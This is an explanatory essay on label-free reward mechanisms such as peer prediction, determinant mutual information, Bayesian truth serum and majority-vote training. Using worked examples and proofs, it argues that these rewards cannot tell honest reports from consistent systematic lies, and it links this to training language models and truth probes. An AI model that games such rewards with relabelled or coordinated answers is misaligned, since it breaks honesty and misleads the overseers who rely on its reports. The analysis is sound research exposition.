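# Why label-free rewards for informative reports can be maximized by consistent systematic lies

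## Rewarding reports when nobody can check the answers

A label-free reward scores reports without using a verified answer to any of the questions. Researchers in economics and computer science first designed such scores to pay survey respondents, reviewers and crowd workers, and machine-learning researchers now use them to train and evaluate AI systems. The reports can be restaurant ratings, labels on photographs, a language model's solutions to mathematics problems, or English descriptions of the activity inside a neural network. Roughly, a report earns the reward by being consistent with something else or helping to predict it, such as another person's rating or the model's other attempts at the same problem.

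A reward that measures only information gives the same score to someone who answers every yes-or-no question correctly and someone who knows the correct answers but always gives the opposite ones. Both sets of answers are equally informative, because a listener who knows that the second person always lies can reverse each answer.

Such a score is useful when there is nothing to check a report against. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give the example of a survey that asks people about their own involvement in crime. Paying people simply for answering does not help, because some will then answer as many questions as they can without trying to be accurate. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, add personal preferences, for which no outside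 truth exists, and events too far in the future to wait for. In other cases the truth exists but is expensive to observe.

Developers of language models face the same difficulty. A computer can check a mathematics answer against a known solution or run a program against a set of tests. But every new task needs its own answer or test, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that these are expensive to produce in expert fields. Once a task approaches or exceeds the level of experts, human judges may need a model's help to find the errors. Models can also learn to mimic mistakes in human demonstrations or exploit flaws in human feedback, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) notes. And some questions about AI systems have no answer key even in principle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised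 Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) wanted to know when a model suspected that it was being tested, but they had no ground truth to compare with because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly.

Label-free rewards take four main forms. Peer prediction rewards a reporter based on how her reports relate to those of others who face the same questions. A consistency objective trains a truth probe, which is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The objective rewards answers that fit together, so a statement and its negation should get opposite values. Majority-vote training, in the version *SpeCal* (2026) describes, samples several answers to one question from a single model and rewards each answer that matches the most common one. Reconstruction rewards go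 to explanations that let a second model rebuild what was explained. For example, one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models describes a set of activations in English, and another turns the description back into activations.

### Signals, reports and relabellings

A reporter's *signal* is what she observes or believes about a question, and her *report* is what she says. Kong and Schoenebeck describe how she turns signals into reports with a table that gives the probability of each possible report for each possible signal. Aznag and colleagues call any processing of the signal before she reports, random or not, a *garbling*. Honest reporting counts as a garbling that changes nothing.

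For questions with the answers "true" and "false", some garblings look like this:

| Rule | Report when the signal is "true" | Report when the signal is "false" | Can a listener who knows the rule recover the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "true" | "false" | Yes |
| Swap | "false" | "true" | Yes |
| Constant | "true" | "true" | No |
| Coin flip | either, with equal chance | either, with equal chance | No |
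| Slightly noisy | "true" nine times in ten | "false" nine times in ten | Only with some errors |

The honest rule and the swap are the only two rules that a listener can undo without error. A *relabelling*, or permutation, is a fixed one-to-one rule that replaces each possible answer with one from the same set. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, an agent reports "good" when her signal is "bad" and "bad" when it is "good". *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), which is about paying organisations that train a shared model on private data, gives an example in which every participant labels pictures of cats "dogs" and pictures of dogs "cats". The number of relabellings grows quickly with the number of possible answers, from two for two answers (counting the one that changes nothing) to 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten.

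A *systematic lie* is a report produced by applying a relabelling, other than the trivial one, to the signal. The word "lie" here implies no intention to deceive. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying means making a statement you believe is false to another person, intending them to believe it is true. A classifier whose two output labels a programmer has accidentally swapped has no such belief or intention, but it still produces systematic lies. The term is also narrower than "deceptive" in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a study of peer prediction for language models. That paper calls a report deceptive if it results from any transformation of the model's own answer except leaving it unchanged. This includes answering "C" to everything, which is not a relabelling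 because it destroys information.

A signal can also differ from the truth. The encyclopedia retells a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the man is with his cousins, but he is in fact in the cemetery, so the report is true even though it contradicts Ibbieta's signal. Likewise, anyone who has an imperfect signal and reverses every answer will be right on the questions where the signal was wrong.

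### A forecaster who is always wrong

Reports are *informative* about something if they help a listener predict it. They are *correct* if they are true when read in their ordinary meaning.

A weather forecaster who says "dry" before every wet day and "rain" before every dry one is always wrong. But a listener who has noticed the pattern will know exactly when to carry an umbrella, so the forecasts are as informative as perfectly accurate ones.

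Meteorologists have separate words for the two qualities. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by and for people who evaluate forecasts, defines accuracy as the level of agreement between forecast and observation, and resolution as the ability of forecasts to sort events into groups with different outcomes. Forecasts can have resolution even when they are wrong. In the site's invented year of forecasts, rain fell on 82 of the 120 days when it was forecast and on 23 of the 245 days when it wasn't, so the forecasts were right on 304 days, or 83% of the time. If every forecast were reversed, accuracy would drop to 17%. The days would still fall into the same two groups, one with rain on 68% of its days and the other with rain on 9%, but the groups' labels would be swapped.

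Reports can also be correct but uninformative. The site gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. A forecaster who issued it every day without checking the weather would be right nearly all the time.

Weather services can easily repair a reversed forecast if they have a record of the weather that followed. According to *Separating the signal from the noise*, an article from ECMWF, Europe's medium-range forecasting centre, adjusting forecast probabilities afterwards can often improve how well they match what happened, but it cannot add resolution. The perverse forecaster's reports already have resolution, so this kind of adjustment can correct them. Without the weather record, a listener who receives a string of "rain" and "dry" reports knows that the days fall into two groups but not which group is wet.

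An *anchor* is anything beyond the label-free reward that distinguishes the truth from its relabellings. The most obvious anchor is a *gold label*, a verified correct answer to a question. Other possible anchors are an assumption that reporters are right more often than not, and a *reader* (the person or model that interprets a report to score it) that always takes "rain" to mean rain.

### Two reporters and a thousand claims

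Suppose two reporters each judge the same 1,000 claims, half of which are true. The *base rate* of a category is the share of questions whose true answer falls in that category, so the base rate of "true" here is 50%. The first reporter is right 90% of the time and the second 80%, whether the claim is true or false. Both honestly report what their signals indicate.

Another assumption is that the two reporters err independently given the truth about a claim, which statisticians call *conditional independence*. Learning that the first reporter got a particular true claim wrong does not change the chance that the second did too. The reports themselves are still correlated, but only because both depend on the truth. Since both reporters are usually right, hearing "true" from one is good reason to expect "true" from the other.

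In expectation, both reporters are right on 0.9 × 0.8 of the 1,000 claims, or 720. Only the first is right on 180, and only the second on 80. Both are wrong on the remaining 20, where they agree because a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. They therefore agree on 720 + 20 = 740 claims, or 74%, compared with 50% for two people flipping coins.

How often the two reporters agree depends on whether their errors are independent, as well as on how accurate each one is. Suppose the second reporter got the same 100 claims wrong as the first, plus 100 others. Each would be as accurate as before, and they would agree on 90% of claims. If their mistakes never fell on the same claim, they would agree on 70%.

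Somebody who sees only the reports, and has no answer key, can still sort the claims into four groups:

| | Second says "true" | Second says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **First says "true"** | 370 | 130 |
| **First says "false"** | 130 | 370 |

This table contains everything that a reward can use if it compares the two reporters' answers and nothing else.

### How much one report tells about the other

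Information theory puts a number on the connection between the two columns of answers. The starting point is surprise. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) *bits* of surprise: 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads, 2 bits for two heads in a row, and 0 for something certain. *Entropy* is the average surprise, and so a measure of how uncertain someone is before the outcome arrives. For a question with two possible outcomes, of probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

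H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The first reporter says "true" on 500 claims and "false" on 500. Before anyone hears from the second reporter, the first reporter's answer to a claim is therefore as uncertain as a fair coin flip, with an entropy of H(0.5) = 1 bit.

Then the second reporter speaks. If she says "true", the chance that the first does too is 370 out of 500, or 74%, and the chance of a match is the same if she says "false". Either way, the listener's odds for the first report change from 50–50 to 74–26. A match would bring 0.43 bits of surprise and a mismatch 1.94. The remaining uncertainty, H(0.74), is the average of these weighted by their probabilities, 0.74 × 0.43 + 0.26 × 1.94, or about 0.83 bits.

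The *mutual information* between two variables is the drop in uncertainty about one of them that comes from learning the other. Here the drop is

1 − H(0.74) ≈ 1 − 0.83 = 0.17 bits per claim.

The first reporter's 1,000 answers take 1,000 bits to store on their own, but about 827 bits for someone who already has the second reporter's list. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) explains that mutual information is symmetric, so the first reporter's answers reveal just as much about the second's. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. If the second reporter flipped coins, agreement would fall to 50%, and 1 − H(0.5) is 0. It is also zero if a reporter says "true" to everything. Mutual information is therefore attractive as a basis for payment, because lazy answers earn nothing and nobody has to check the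 claims to detect them.

The number also comes straight from the four-cell table, by a formula that Kong and Schoenebeck use. For each cell, divide the actual share of claims by the share that independent reporters would produce, take the logarithm, and average over the claims. Independence would put 25% of claims in every cell. The matching cells hold 37% each, the others 13%, and the calculation is

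0.74 × log₂(0.37 / 0.25) + 0.26 × log₂(0.13 / 0.25) ≈ 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.17 bits.

We can calculate how much each reporter's answer reveals about whether a claim is true in the same way, using accuracy in place of agreement. The first reporter's answer carries 1 − H(0.9), or 0.53 bits, and the second's carries 1 − H(0.8), or 0.28 bits. Both figures exceed the 0.17 bits that the reporters share with each other, and neither could be smaller than that because of the *data processing inequality*. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) states this inequality for any chain of three variables whose two ends are independent given the middle one. It implies that the ends can share no more information with each other than either shares with the middle. Here the truth is the middle variable, and each reporter adds her own noise. Applied to a single reporter, the same inequality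 means that garbling her signal cannot increase its mutual information with anything else.

Without an answer key, we can see only the 0.17 bits, and many pairs of reporters would produce them. A reporter who is always right and one who is right 74% of the time would also agree on 74% of claims, as would two reporters who are each right about 85% of the time. With a base rate of one half and independent errors, all of these pairs produce the same numbers in the four cells.

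## Why a consistent relabelling earns the same reward

Suppose the first reporter starts reversing every answer while the second does not. The two now agree on 26% of the claims instead of 74%, and every cell of their table changes. But each report is still exactly as informative about the other, at 0.17 bits per claim, so the reward is the same. This does not depend on these particular numbers, and it holds for many rewards besides mutual information measured in bits.

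### A garbling and its inverse

Let X be the first reporter's signal, Y the second reporter's report, and G(X; Y) the reward that the first can expect for reporting her signal as it is. The reward obeys the data processing inequality if, for every garbling T,

G(T(X); Y) ≤ G(X; Y),

whatever the relation between X and Y. The garbling may not draw on anything else connected with Y. A reporter who peeks at the other's answers is doing more than garbling her signal.

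Shannon mutual information, which is measured in bits, obeys the inequality because garbling a signal adds no new information about Y. Someone who has both the signal and the garbled report can therefore predict Y exactly as well as someone who has only the signal. Taking the signal away cannot improve the first person's predictions, so the garbled report alone is at most as informative about Y as the signal.

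A short lemma in Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, shows what follows for relabellings. Swapping "true" and "false" is a garbling, so it cannot raise the reward:

G(swap(X); Y) ≤ G(X; Y).

Now take the swapped answers as the starting point. Swapping them again is also a garbling, and it restores the original answers, so

G(X; Y) ≤ G(swap(X); Y).

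Both lines can hold only if the two rewards are equal. With more than two answers, the argument is the same, except that the second step uses the inverse of the relabelling. If the relabelling turns A into B, B into C and C into A, its inverse turns B back into A, C into B and A into C.

Noise has no such inverse. Suppose the first reporter replaces a random half of her answers with coin flips, so that she reports each signal correctly 75% of the time. Undoing this on average would require a rule that outputs "true" with probability 150% after one answer and −50% after the other.

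The second line of the proof requires the inequality to hold for every relation between the reporters, including the unusual case in which one nearly always says the opposite of the other. A designer who knew that reporters were usually right could require it for fewer relations, and the proof would no longer work. But that knowledge is an anchor that the label-free reward does not provide.

Aznag and colleagues use the term "mutual information" for any function of the joint table that meets three conditions: the first reporter cannot raise it by garbling, the second reporter cannot either, and it is zero when the reports are independent. The first condition alone ensures that relabelling by the first reporter leaves the function's value unchanged, and the second does the same for the other reporter. The result therefore covers every reward of this kind, whether or not it is defined with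 logarithms or measured in bits.

For two answers, Aznag and colleagues prove that a reporter can build any garbling by alternating between swapping the answers and changing some fraction of one answer into the other. The half-random reporter above could get the same result by changing a third of her "false" answers to "true", swapping everything, changing a quarter of the resulting "false" answers to "true", and swapping back. A smooth reward therefore obeys the inequality if swaps leave it unchanged and small one-way changes never raise it. A designer who wants protection against all garblings has to accept that honesty and the swap earn the same reward.

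### Three ways to measure the same table

In the running example, the four cells hold 37%, 13%, 13% and 37% of the claims. Kong and Schoenebeck describe a family of measures, called *f-mutual information*, that compare these shares with the shares that independent reporters would produce. If p is a cell's actual share and q its share under independence, the measure is the sum over all cells of

p × f(q / p),

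where f is a convex function (one that curves upward or is straight) with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = −log₂ x gives Shannon mutual information. Choosing f(x) = |x − 1| gives a simpler measure based on *total variation*, which adds up the gaps between p and q without regard to sign. Each cell here differs from 25% by 12 percentage points, so the total is 0.48.

A relabelling by the first reporter swaps the rows of the table. Each p moves to a new cell together with its q, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order. This gives a second proof for the whole family, without using the inequality.

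The third measure is the *determinant*. For a table with two rows and two columns, it is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the other two:

0.37 × 0.37 − 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.12.

When the first reporter swaps her answers, the 13% and 37% cells switch positions and the determinant becomes −0.12. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) defines *determinant mutual information* as the determinant's absolute value, which is still 0.12.

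| Rule the first reporter applies | Agreement | Shannon (bits) | Total variation | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 74% | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Swap | 26% | 0.17 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Coin flips for half the answers | 62% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Always "true" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the fact that garbling multiplies the table's determinant by the garbling's own determinant. For two answers, the garbling's determinant is the chance of saying "true" after a "true" signal minus the chance of saying "true" after a "false" one. It is 1 for honesty, −1 for the swap, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the half-random reporter, and 0 for someone who always gives the same answer. For any number of answers, its absolute value is at most 1, and equals 1 only for relabellings. So if the determinant of the honest table is not zero, relabellings are the only strategies that tie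 with honesty.

The proviso matters once there are three or more answers. Kong's 2026 paper gives a three-answer table in which the first reporter's third answer implies odds exactly midway between those implied by the other two. The reports are clearly related, but the determinant is zero, so reporters would earn nothing on average, whether or not they were honest.

*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) also gives determinant mutual information a geometric interpretation, in which a table's informativeness is the volume of the set of tables that garbling it can produce. With two answers, this set is a parallelogram whose corners are honesty, the swap, always "true" and always "false", and its area is proportional to the absolute value of the determinant. A reporter who starts from swapped answers can reach the same parallelogram,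 because swapping them back is itself a garbling.

### Paying for information with a handful of tasks

Kong and Schoenebeck turned the inequality into a general payment scheme, the *Mutual Information Paradigm*. The organiser pays each person the mutual information between her reports and those of another reporter chosen at random. Every way of turning signals into reports is a garbling, so honesty maximizes her expected payment no matter what the others do. Every relabelling maximizes it too, so Kong and Schoenebeck guarantee honesty a strict advantage only over strategies that are not relabellings, and only under some conditions on the signals.

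The recipe requires the organiser to know the true shares in the joint table, but in practice she sees only a limited number of reports. She can instead use an *unbiased estimator*, a payment rule whose average equals the mutual information. Reporters who care about their expected earnings then have the same incentives as before.

No payment rule that uses a fixed number of tasks can have an expected payment exactly equal to Shannon mutual information for every table. With d tasks, the chance of any particular sequence of d report pairs is a product of d cell shares. The expected payment is the sum of these products, each weighted by the payment for that sequence, so it is a polynomial in the shares of degree at most d. Shannon's formula contains logarithms of the shares and is not a polynomial.

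The squared determinant is a polynomial of degree 2k when there are k possible answers, so its degree is 4 for yes-or-no tasks. Kong's 2019 mechanism estimates it by splitting the tasks into two batches, tallying the report pairs in each batch in a matrix, and multiplying the two matrices' determinants. Kong gives an example with 11 yes-or-no tasks on which two reporters' answers tend to go in opposite directions. The determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. If either reporter reversed all her answers, both determinants would change sign and the payment would still be 24. Reversing therefore leaves the payment unchanged for every set of answers, as well as on average.

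Aznag and colleagues worked out the four-task rule whose payments vary least. Two reporters earn 8/3 each if both give two answers of each kind and they either agree on all four tasks or disagree on all four. They lose 4/3 if each of the four possible combinations of their answers occurs once, and earn nothing for any other pattern.

In the running example, these three patterns have probabilities of 11.2%, 0.2% and 5.6%. The average payment is

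8/3 × 0.114 − 4/3 × 0.056 ≈ 0.23,

which is 16 × 0.12², the squared determinant rescaled so that its highest possible value is 1. If the first reporter swaps her answers, the probabilities of full agreement and full disagreement trade places. Both patterns pay the same, so she neither gains nor loses.

Designers have few other rules to choose from. Aznag and colleagues proved that when there are two possible answers, three tasks allow no useful payment of this kind, and four or five allow only multiples of the squared determinant. Other rules become possible at six tasks. Kong's 2026 paper generalizes the four-task minimum to 2k tasks for k answers. It also shows that if one person rates restaurants from one to five stars and the other says only yes or no, the person with more options must earn zero on average under any rule that meets the conditions with a fixed number of tasks.

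Whether the organiser can break the tie by comparing reports with the truth depends on how she compares them. Kong's 2019 paper defines a grader's quality as the squared determinant of the table that compares the grader's grades with the true ones. In the running example, the reporter who is right 90% of the time has a quality of 0.04, and the one who is right 80% of the time has 0.0225. A reporter who is always right and one who is always wrong would both reach the maximum of 0.0625.

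Kong proves that, with at least three informative reporters whose errors are independent given the truth, differences in expected payment are proportional to differences in this quality. The organiser can therefore rank graders without an answer key just as she would with one. But relabelling doesn't change this measure of quality, so a grader who always reported the opposite of the truth would rank at the top.

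### When one reporter flips and when both do

If the reward is for simple agreement, by contrast, the first reporter loses most of her reward by flipping alone, because agreement drops from 74% to 26%. If both reporters flip, every match remains a match and agreement returns to 74%.

The proof from the data processing inequality does not apply here, because agreement violates the inequality. Two people with opposite tastes might honestly agree on only 26% of restaurants. One of them could raise agreement to 74% by reversing her answers, which is a garbling. A reward that can penalize a person who alone reverses her answers in one population will therefore encourage lying in another.

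Simple agreement has another defect, which *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) illustrates with two programs that forecast whether startups will succeed. Programs trained only to agree can both end up forecasting success with 100% certainty for every company. A common fix, due to Dasgupta and Ghosh, is to subtract the rate at which two reporters agree when their answers come from different tasks. In the running example that rate is 50%, so honest reporters score 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24.

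| | Agreement | Agreement minus chance | Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 74% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Only the first flips | 26% | −0.24 | 0.17 |
| Both flip | 74% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Both always say "true" | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With two possible answers, agreement minus chance agreement equals twice the determinant of the reports' joint distribution matrix, including its sign. If the reward keeps that sign, one reporter flipping their answers alone lowers it. The determinant's absolute value obeys the data processing inequality, but a lone flip leaves it unchanged. When both reporters flip, the determinant stays the same, so the reward does too, with or without the sign.

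*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) allows the weaker kind of blindness in its definition of a "strong truthful" payment rule. Under such a rule, honesty by both people must beat every other pair of strategies, except that it may tie when both apply the same relabelling. The rule therefore rewards a reporter for using the same code as her peers, so if they have all flipped their reports, she earns more by flipping hers too.

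With k possible answers, there are k! relabellings (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), or 6 for three answers. If the reward is unchanged only when all reporters use the same relabelling, there are k! tied arrangements, however many reporters there are. If each reporter can relabel independently without changing the reward, two reporters have k! × k! tied arrangements, or 36 for three answers and about 13 trillion for ten. Rewarding agreement removes most of these by making the reporters use the same relabelling, so identifying it takes fewer verified labels. In majority-vote training, all the sampled answers come from one model, so they already share any relabelling the model has learned.

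### Numbers, forecasts and text

A report can be a temperature, a probability or a paragraph of English, rather than a choice from a short list. There are infinitely many reversible ways to recode a number, such as converting it from Celsius to Fahrenheit, cubing it or putting a minus sign in front of it.

*Estimating Mutual Information* proves that the Shannon mutual information between continuous variables does not change under any smooth, reversible recoding of each variable. Stretching a variable's scale lowers the probability density at each point, but it lowers the joint density and the product of the separate densities by the same factor. Mutual information depends on the ratio of the two, so the factor cancels.

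Other common measures lack this property. Cubing one person's figures usually changes their correlation with another's, and *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) notes that correlation-based measures in general are not invariant in this way. A designer could use that sensitivity to discourage strange scales, but if both people flipped the sign of their figures, the correlation would still be unchanged.

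*Beyond Normal* (2023), a study of methods for estimating mutual information, points out that a recoding can change an estimate from a finite sample even when it leaves the true value unchanged. In practice, training that maximizes an estimate may therefore favour one code over another. But the advantage comes from the estimation method, and there is no general reason for it to go to the honest scale.

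The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose a writer replaces every word using a fixed dictionary that pairs "hot" with "cold", "rise" with "fall" and so on. A listener with the dictionary can restore the original, so the text's Shannon mutual information with any other variable is unchanged. A code may also have more possible reports than signals, as when a writer expresses a yes or no as a full sentence. The squared determinant can't be used in that case because it needs a table with equal numbers of rows and columns. Kong's 2026 paper proves that no useful measure can both satisfy the inequality across such changes of size and be estimated without bias from a fixed number of tasks.

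In the startup example, two programs forecast whether a company will succeed. One sees the company's features and the other sees survey answers from amateur investors. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that these two sources are conditionally independent given whether the company succeeded. Under this assumption and a mild condition on the probabilities, they prove that the programs maximize their f-mutual information reward if and only if both give the best possible forecasts or permuted versions of them. In a permuted version, a program that should say "73% success" says "73% failure" instead.

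Sometimes the range of optimal solutions is even wider. If the second source is a noisy copy of the true answer, a program that forecasts the noisy copy can earn as much reward as one that forecasts the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck conclude that this ambiguity cannot be removed without side information.

### The same rule on every task

So far each reporter has applied one rule to every task. Kong's 2019 paper explicitly assumes this and calls it a *consistent strategy*. It also assumes that the tasks look alike before anyone sees them, with every pair of signals drawn from the same joint table. The reporters also do not communicate.

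Suppose the first reporter is honest on odd-numbered claims and swaps her answers on even-numbered ones, while the second is honest throughout. They agree on 74% of the odd-numbered claims and 26% of the even-numbered ones, or 50% overall. The pooled table then has 25% in every cell and her reward falls to zero, even though someone who knew the pattern could recover all her signals. When the other reporter is consistent, a lie earns the full reward only if it is consistent too.

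But if both reporters alternate in step, they still agree on 74% of claims. With 1,000 claims there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such patterns, and each earns the same agreement reward as honesty if both reporters follow it. The organiser can break up patterns based on task numbers by giving each person the tasks in a separate random order. Shuffling does not break up patterns based on content, such as reversing every claim that contains the word "not", and truth probes can end up with similar per-question swaps.

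Kong credits *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) with showing that the consistency assumption is unnecessary when the expected payment is a linear function of the joint table. With such a payment, a reporter who switches between reporting strategies earns the average of what each would earn separately. Agreement minus chance is linear, so in the example above, a reporter who is honest half the time (earning 0.24) and swaps labels the other half (earning −0.24) averages zero. The squared determinant is not linear, so Kong had to keep the assumption.

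Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, considered a reporter who sees all the tasks before answering any and chooses all her answers together, as a student grading a stack of essays might. As long as the other reporters stay consistent, honesty still maximizes her payment under Kong's determinant rule, but other strategies tie with it. With three or more possible answers, she can earn the same payment by using one relabelling in the first batch and a different one in the second, provided that both are even or both are odd (a relabelling is even if it amounts to an even number of two-answer swaps). With three answers, 18 of the 36 possible pairs of relabellings qualify.

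Coordinated patterns can earn more than honest reports. In Frongillo's example, two people receive identical fifty-fifty signals on four tasks, which the organiser splits into two pairs. Honest reporters earn something only if the signals differ within each pair, which happens a quarter of the time, so their average payment is 1/4. If both ignore their signals and answer "high, low, high, low", each earns 1 for certain. These reports carry no information, but the inequality's guarantee that independent reports earn nothing fails because the shared pattern links them.

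Reporters can also exploit rules under which the number of tasks depends on earlier reports. In one scheme from Aznag and colleagues, if the first two pairs of reports match, the organiser keeps asking until the first person repeats her opening answer, and pays her more the longer this takes. She can raise her payment as far as she likes by not repeating that answer. She couldn't do this by garbling each signal separately, because she has to remember what she said before.

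Dissimilar tasks can distort the reward even when every reporter is consistent. Suppose each person sees "true" for 90% of the claims in one batch and 10% in another batch of the same size, and their signals are independent within each batch. Once the batch is known, one person's answer doesn't help predict the other's. But the pooled table has 41% in each matching cell and 9% in each of the others. Its determinant is 0.16, so this pair would earn more than the two reporters whose signals track the truth of individual claims.

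The organiser can avoid this by scoring each batch separately, but that allows more relabellings. If a reporter's reward stays the same when she alone flips her answers, she can now report honestly on one topic and reverse her answers on another without losing any reward. With ten topics and two possible answers to each, she has 1,024 ways to earn the full reward.

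## What peer-prediction mechanisms guarantee

Peer prediction treats reporting as a game. Each player privately observes a signal, chooses a rule for turning signals into reports, and receives a payment that depends on everybody's reports. The players share a *common prior*: before anyone sees her own signal, they agree on how likely each combination of signals is. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of rules, one for each player, such that no player can raise her expected payment by changing only her own rule. The equilibrium is *strict* if any such change would lower her expected payment.

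Designers usually guarantee that honesty is a strict equilibrium, which means that a player who expects the others to be honest also expects a higher reward from honesty than from any other strategy. The guarantee doesn't apply if she expects the others to be dishonest, and much of the field's history concerns the other strategies players might use.

### Forecasting another player's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. The organiser knows the prior and uses each player's report to forecast another player's. In the running example, when one reporter says "true", the other has a 74% chance of saying "true" as well, so the organiser enters a forecast of 74% on the first reporter's behalf and pays her for its accuracy. The payment formula is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster earns the most on average by giving her real probabilities. One such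 formula, the Brier rule, pays 1 minus twice the squared error, so the reporter earns 0.86 when the two reports match and loses 0.10 when they don't.

Two honest reporters match on 74% of claims and earn 0.62 on average. If one of them alone reverses her answers, she earns 0.15, so honesty is a strict equilibrium. But if both say "true" to everything, they always match and earn 0.86 without reading the claims. If both reverse their answers, they again match on 74% of claims and earn 0.62.

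Researchers worried most that uninformative reports would pay more than honest ones. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Jurca and Faltings showed that when two people answer one yes-or-no question and report nothing else, some equilibrium in which the reports carry no information always pays more than honesty.

In Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, each respondent gives her own answer and also forecasts how many other people will give each answer. The organiser, who no longer needs to know the prior, pays for the accuracy of the forecast and adds an "information score". This score is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of people who gave the respondent's answer and the share that another respondent forecast for it. If 60% of people say that they liked a film when the forecast was 40%, each "yes" earns log₂(0.6/0.4), or 0.58, and each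 "no" loses 0.58. Honesty raises a respondent's expected score because somebody who liked the film takes her own reaction as evidence about other people's, and so expects "yes" to be more common than others forecast.

If every respondent swaps "yes" and "no" in both her answer and her forecast, the people who liked the film say "no", and 60% of all answers are "no" against a forecast of 40%. These people still earn 0.58, and the forecasts are as accurate as the honest ones. Swapping only the answers would generally lower the forecasting payment, because the forecasts would no longer match the answers. Prelec's theorem, as restated in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023), says that as the number of respondents grows without limit, respondents earn strictly more in the honest equilibrium than in any other except the relabelled ones.

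### Comparing answers across tasks

Forecasts are awkward to collect, and people reason badly about probabilities. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh avoided the need for forecasts by giving each person several similar tasks. The organiser secretly picks one task that both people answered as the bonus task, and two others as penalty tasks. Both people earn 1 if their answers to the bonus task match. They lose 1 if the first person's answer to one penalty task matches the second person's answer to the other. Their average reward is the probability that they agree on the same task minus the probability that they would agree by chance. The two reporters in the running example earn an average of 0.24 each if both are honest or both flip their answers, −0.24 if only one flips, and 0 if both always say "true".

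Empty reports now earn nothing, which solves the older problem. But both reporters being honest and both flipping their reports are strict equilibria that earn the same reward. If one reporter's partner has flipped, that reporter would lose 0.48 by switching back to honest reports.

With three or more possible answers, the payment can also reward people for merging categories. If one grader thinks an essay deserves a 1, another is more likely than usual to think it deserves a 1 or a 2. The two can therefore raise their agreement by reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2. The payment protects against this only if one grader's seeing an answer makes every other answer less likely for the other grader. *Informed Truthfulness* checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible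 grades and for none of those with four or five.

The paper's remedy, now known as *Correlated Agreement*, counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A 1 and a 2 can then match, so the graders don't need to merge them. Honest answers earn at least as much as any other strategy and strictly more than answering without looking. However, the guarantee is weaker than Dasgupta and Ghosh's in another way. If two answers match exactly the same set of partner answers, as "monkey" and "ape" might in a photo-labelling task, players can substitute one for the other without lowering their reward.

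### Two worlds that produce the same reports

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that the tie between honesty and joint lying extends beyond these particular payments. They assume that the organiser sees only the reports and uses a fixed formula to turn them into payments. She doesn't know the prior, so she has to use the same formula whatever the prior is. The players know the prior and, in equilibrium, one another's strategies. The last assumption is that if one prior is possible, so is the same prior with the names of the signals exchanged.

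Suppose that in one town, 70% of diners' signals are "good" and 30% are "bad". A second town is identical except that "good" and "bad" are exchanged everywhere, so 30% of its signals are "good". If diners in the first town report honestly and diners in the second all swap their answers, both towns send in 70% "good" reports, and any combination of reports is as likely in one town as in the other.

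Diners in the two towns also face the same incentives. Someone who says "good" in the first town has the same expectations about other people's reports as someone who says "good" in the second, so each would gain or lose the same amount by changing their report. If honesty is a strict equilibrium in every town, then joint lying is too.

Write H₁ and H₂ for the average payment to honest diners in the two towns, and L₁ and L₂ for the payment when everyone lies. Honest diners in the first town produce the same reports as lying diners in the second, so H₁ = L₂. The same argument with the towns exchanged gives H₂ = L₁. If honesty paid strictly more in both towns, we would have

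H₁ > L₁ = H₂ > L₂ = H₁,

and H₁ would be greater than itself. With more than two answers, the chain runs through more towns, each a further relabelling of the last, until the original names return.

The theorem rules out a payment that favours honesty in every town, but a payment can favour honesty in some towns. For example, the organiser could give each diner a bonus whenever most of the other diners' reports are "good". Diners would then earn more from honesty than from joint lying in the first town, but less, by the same amount, in the second.

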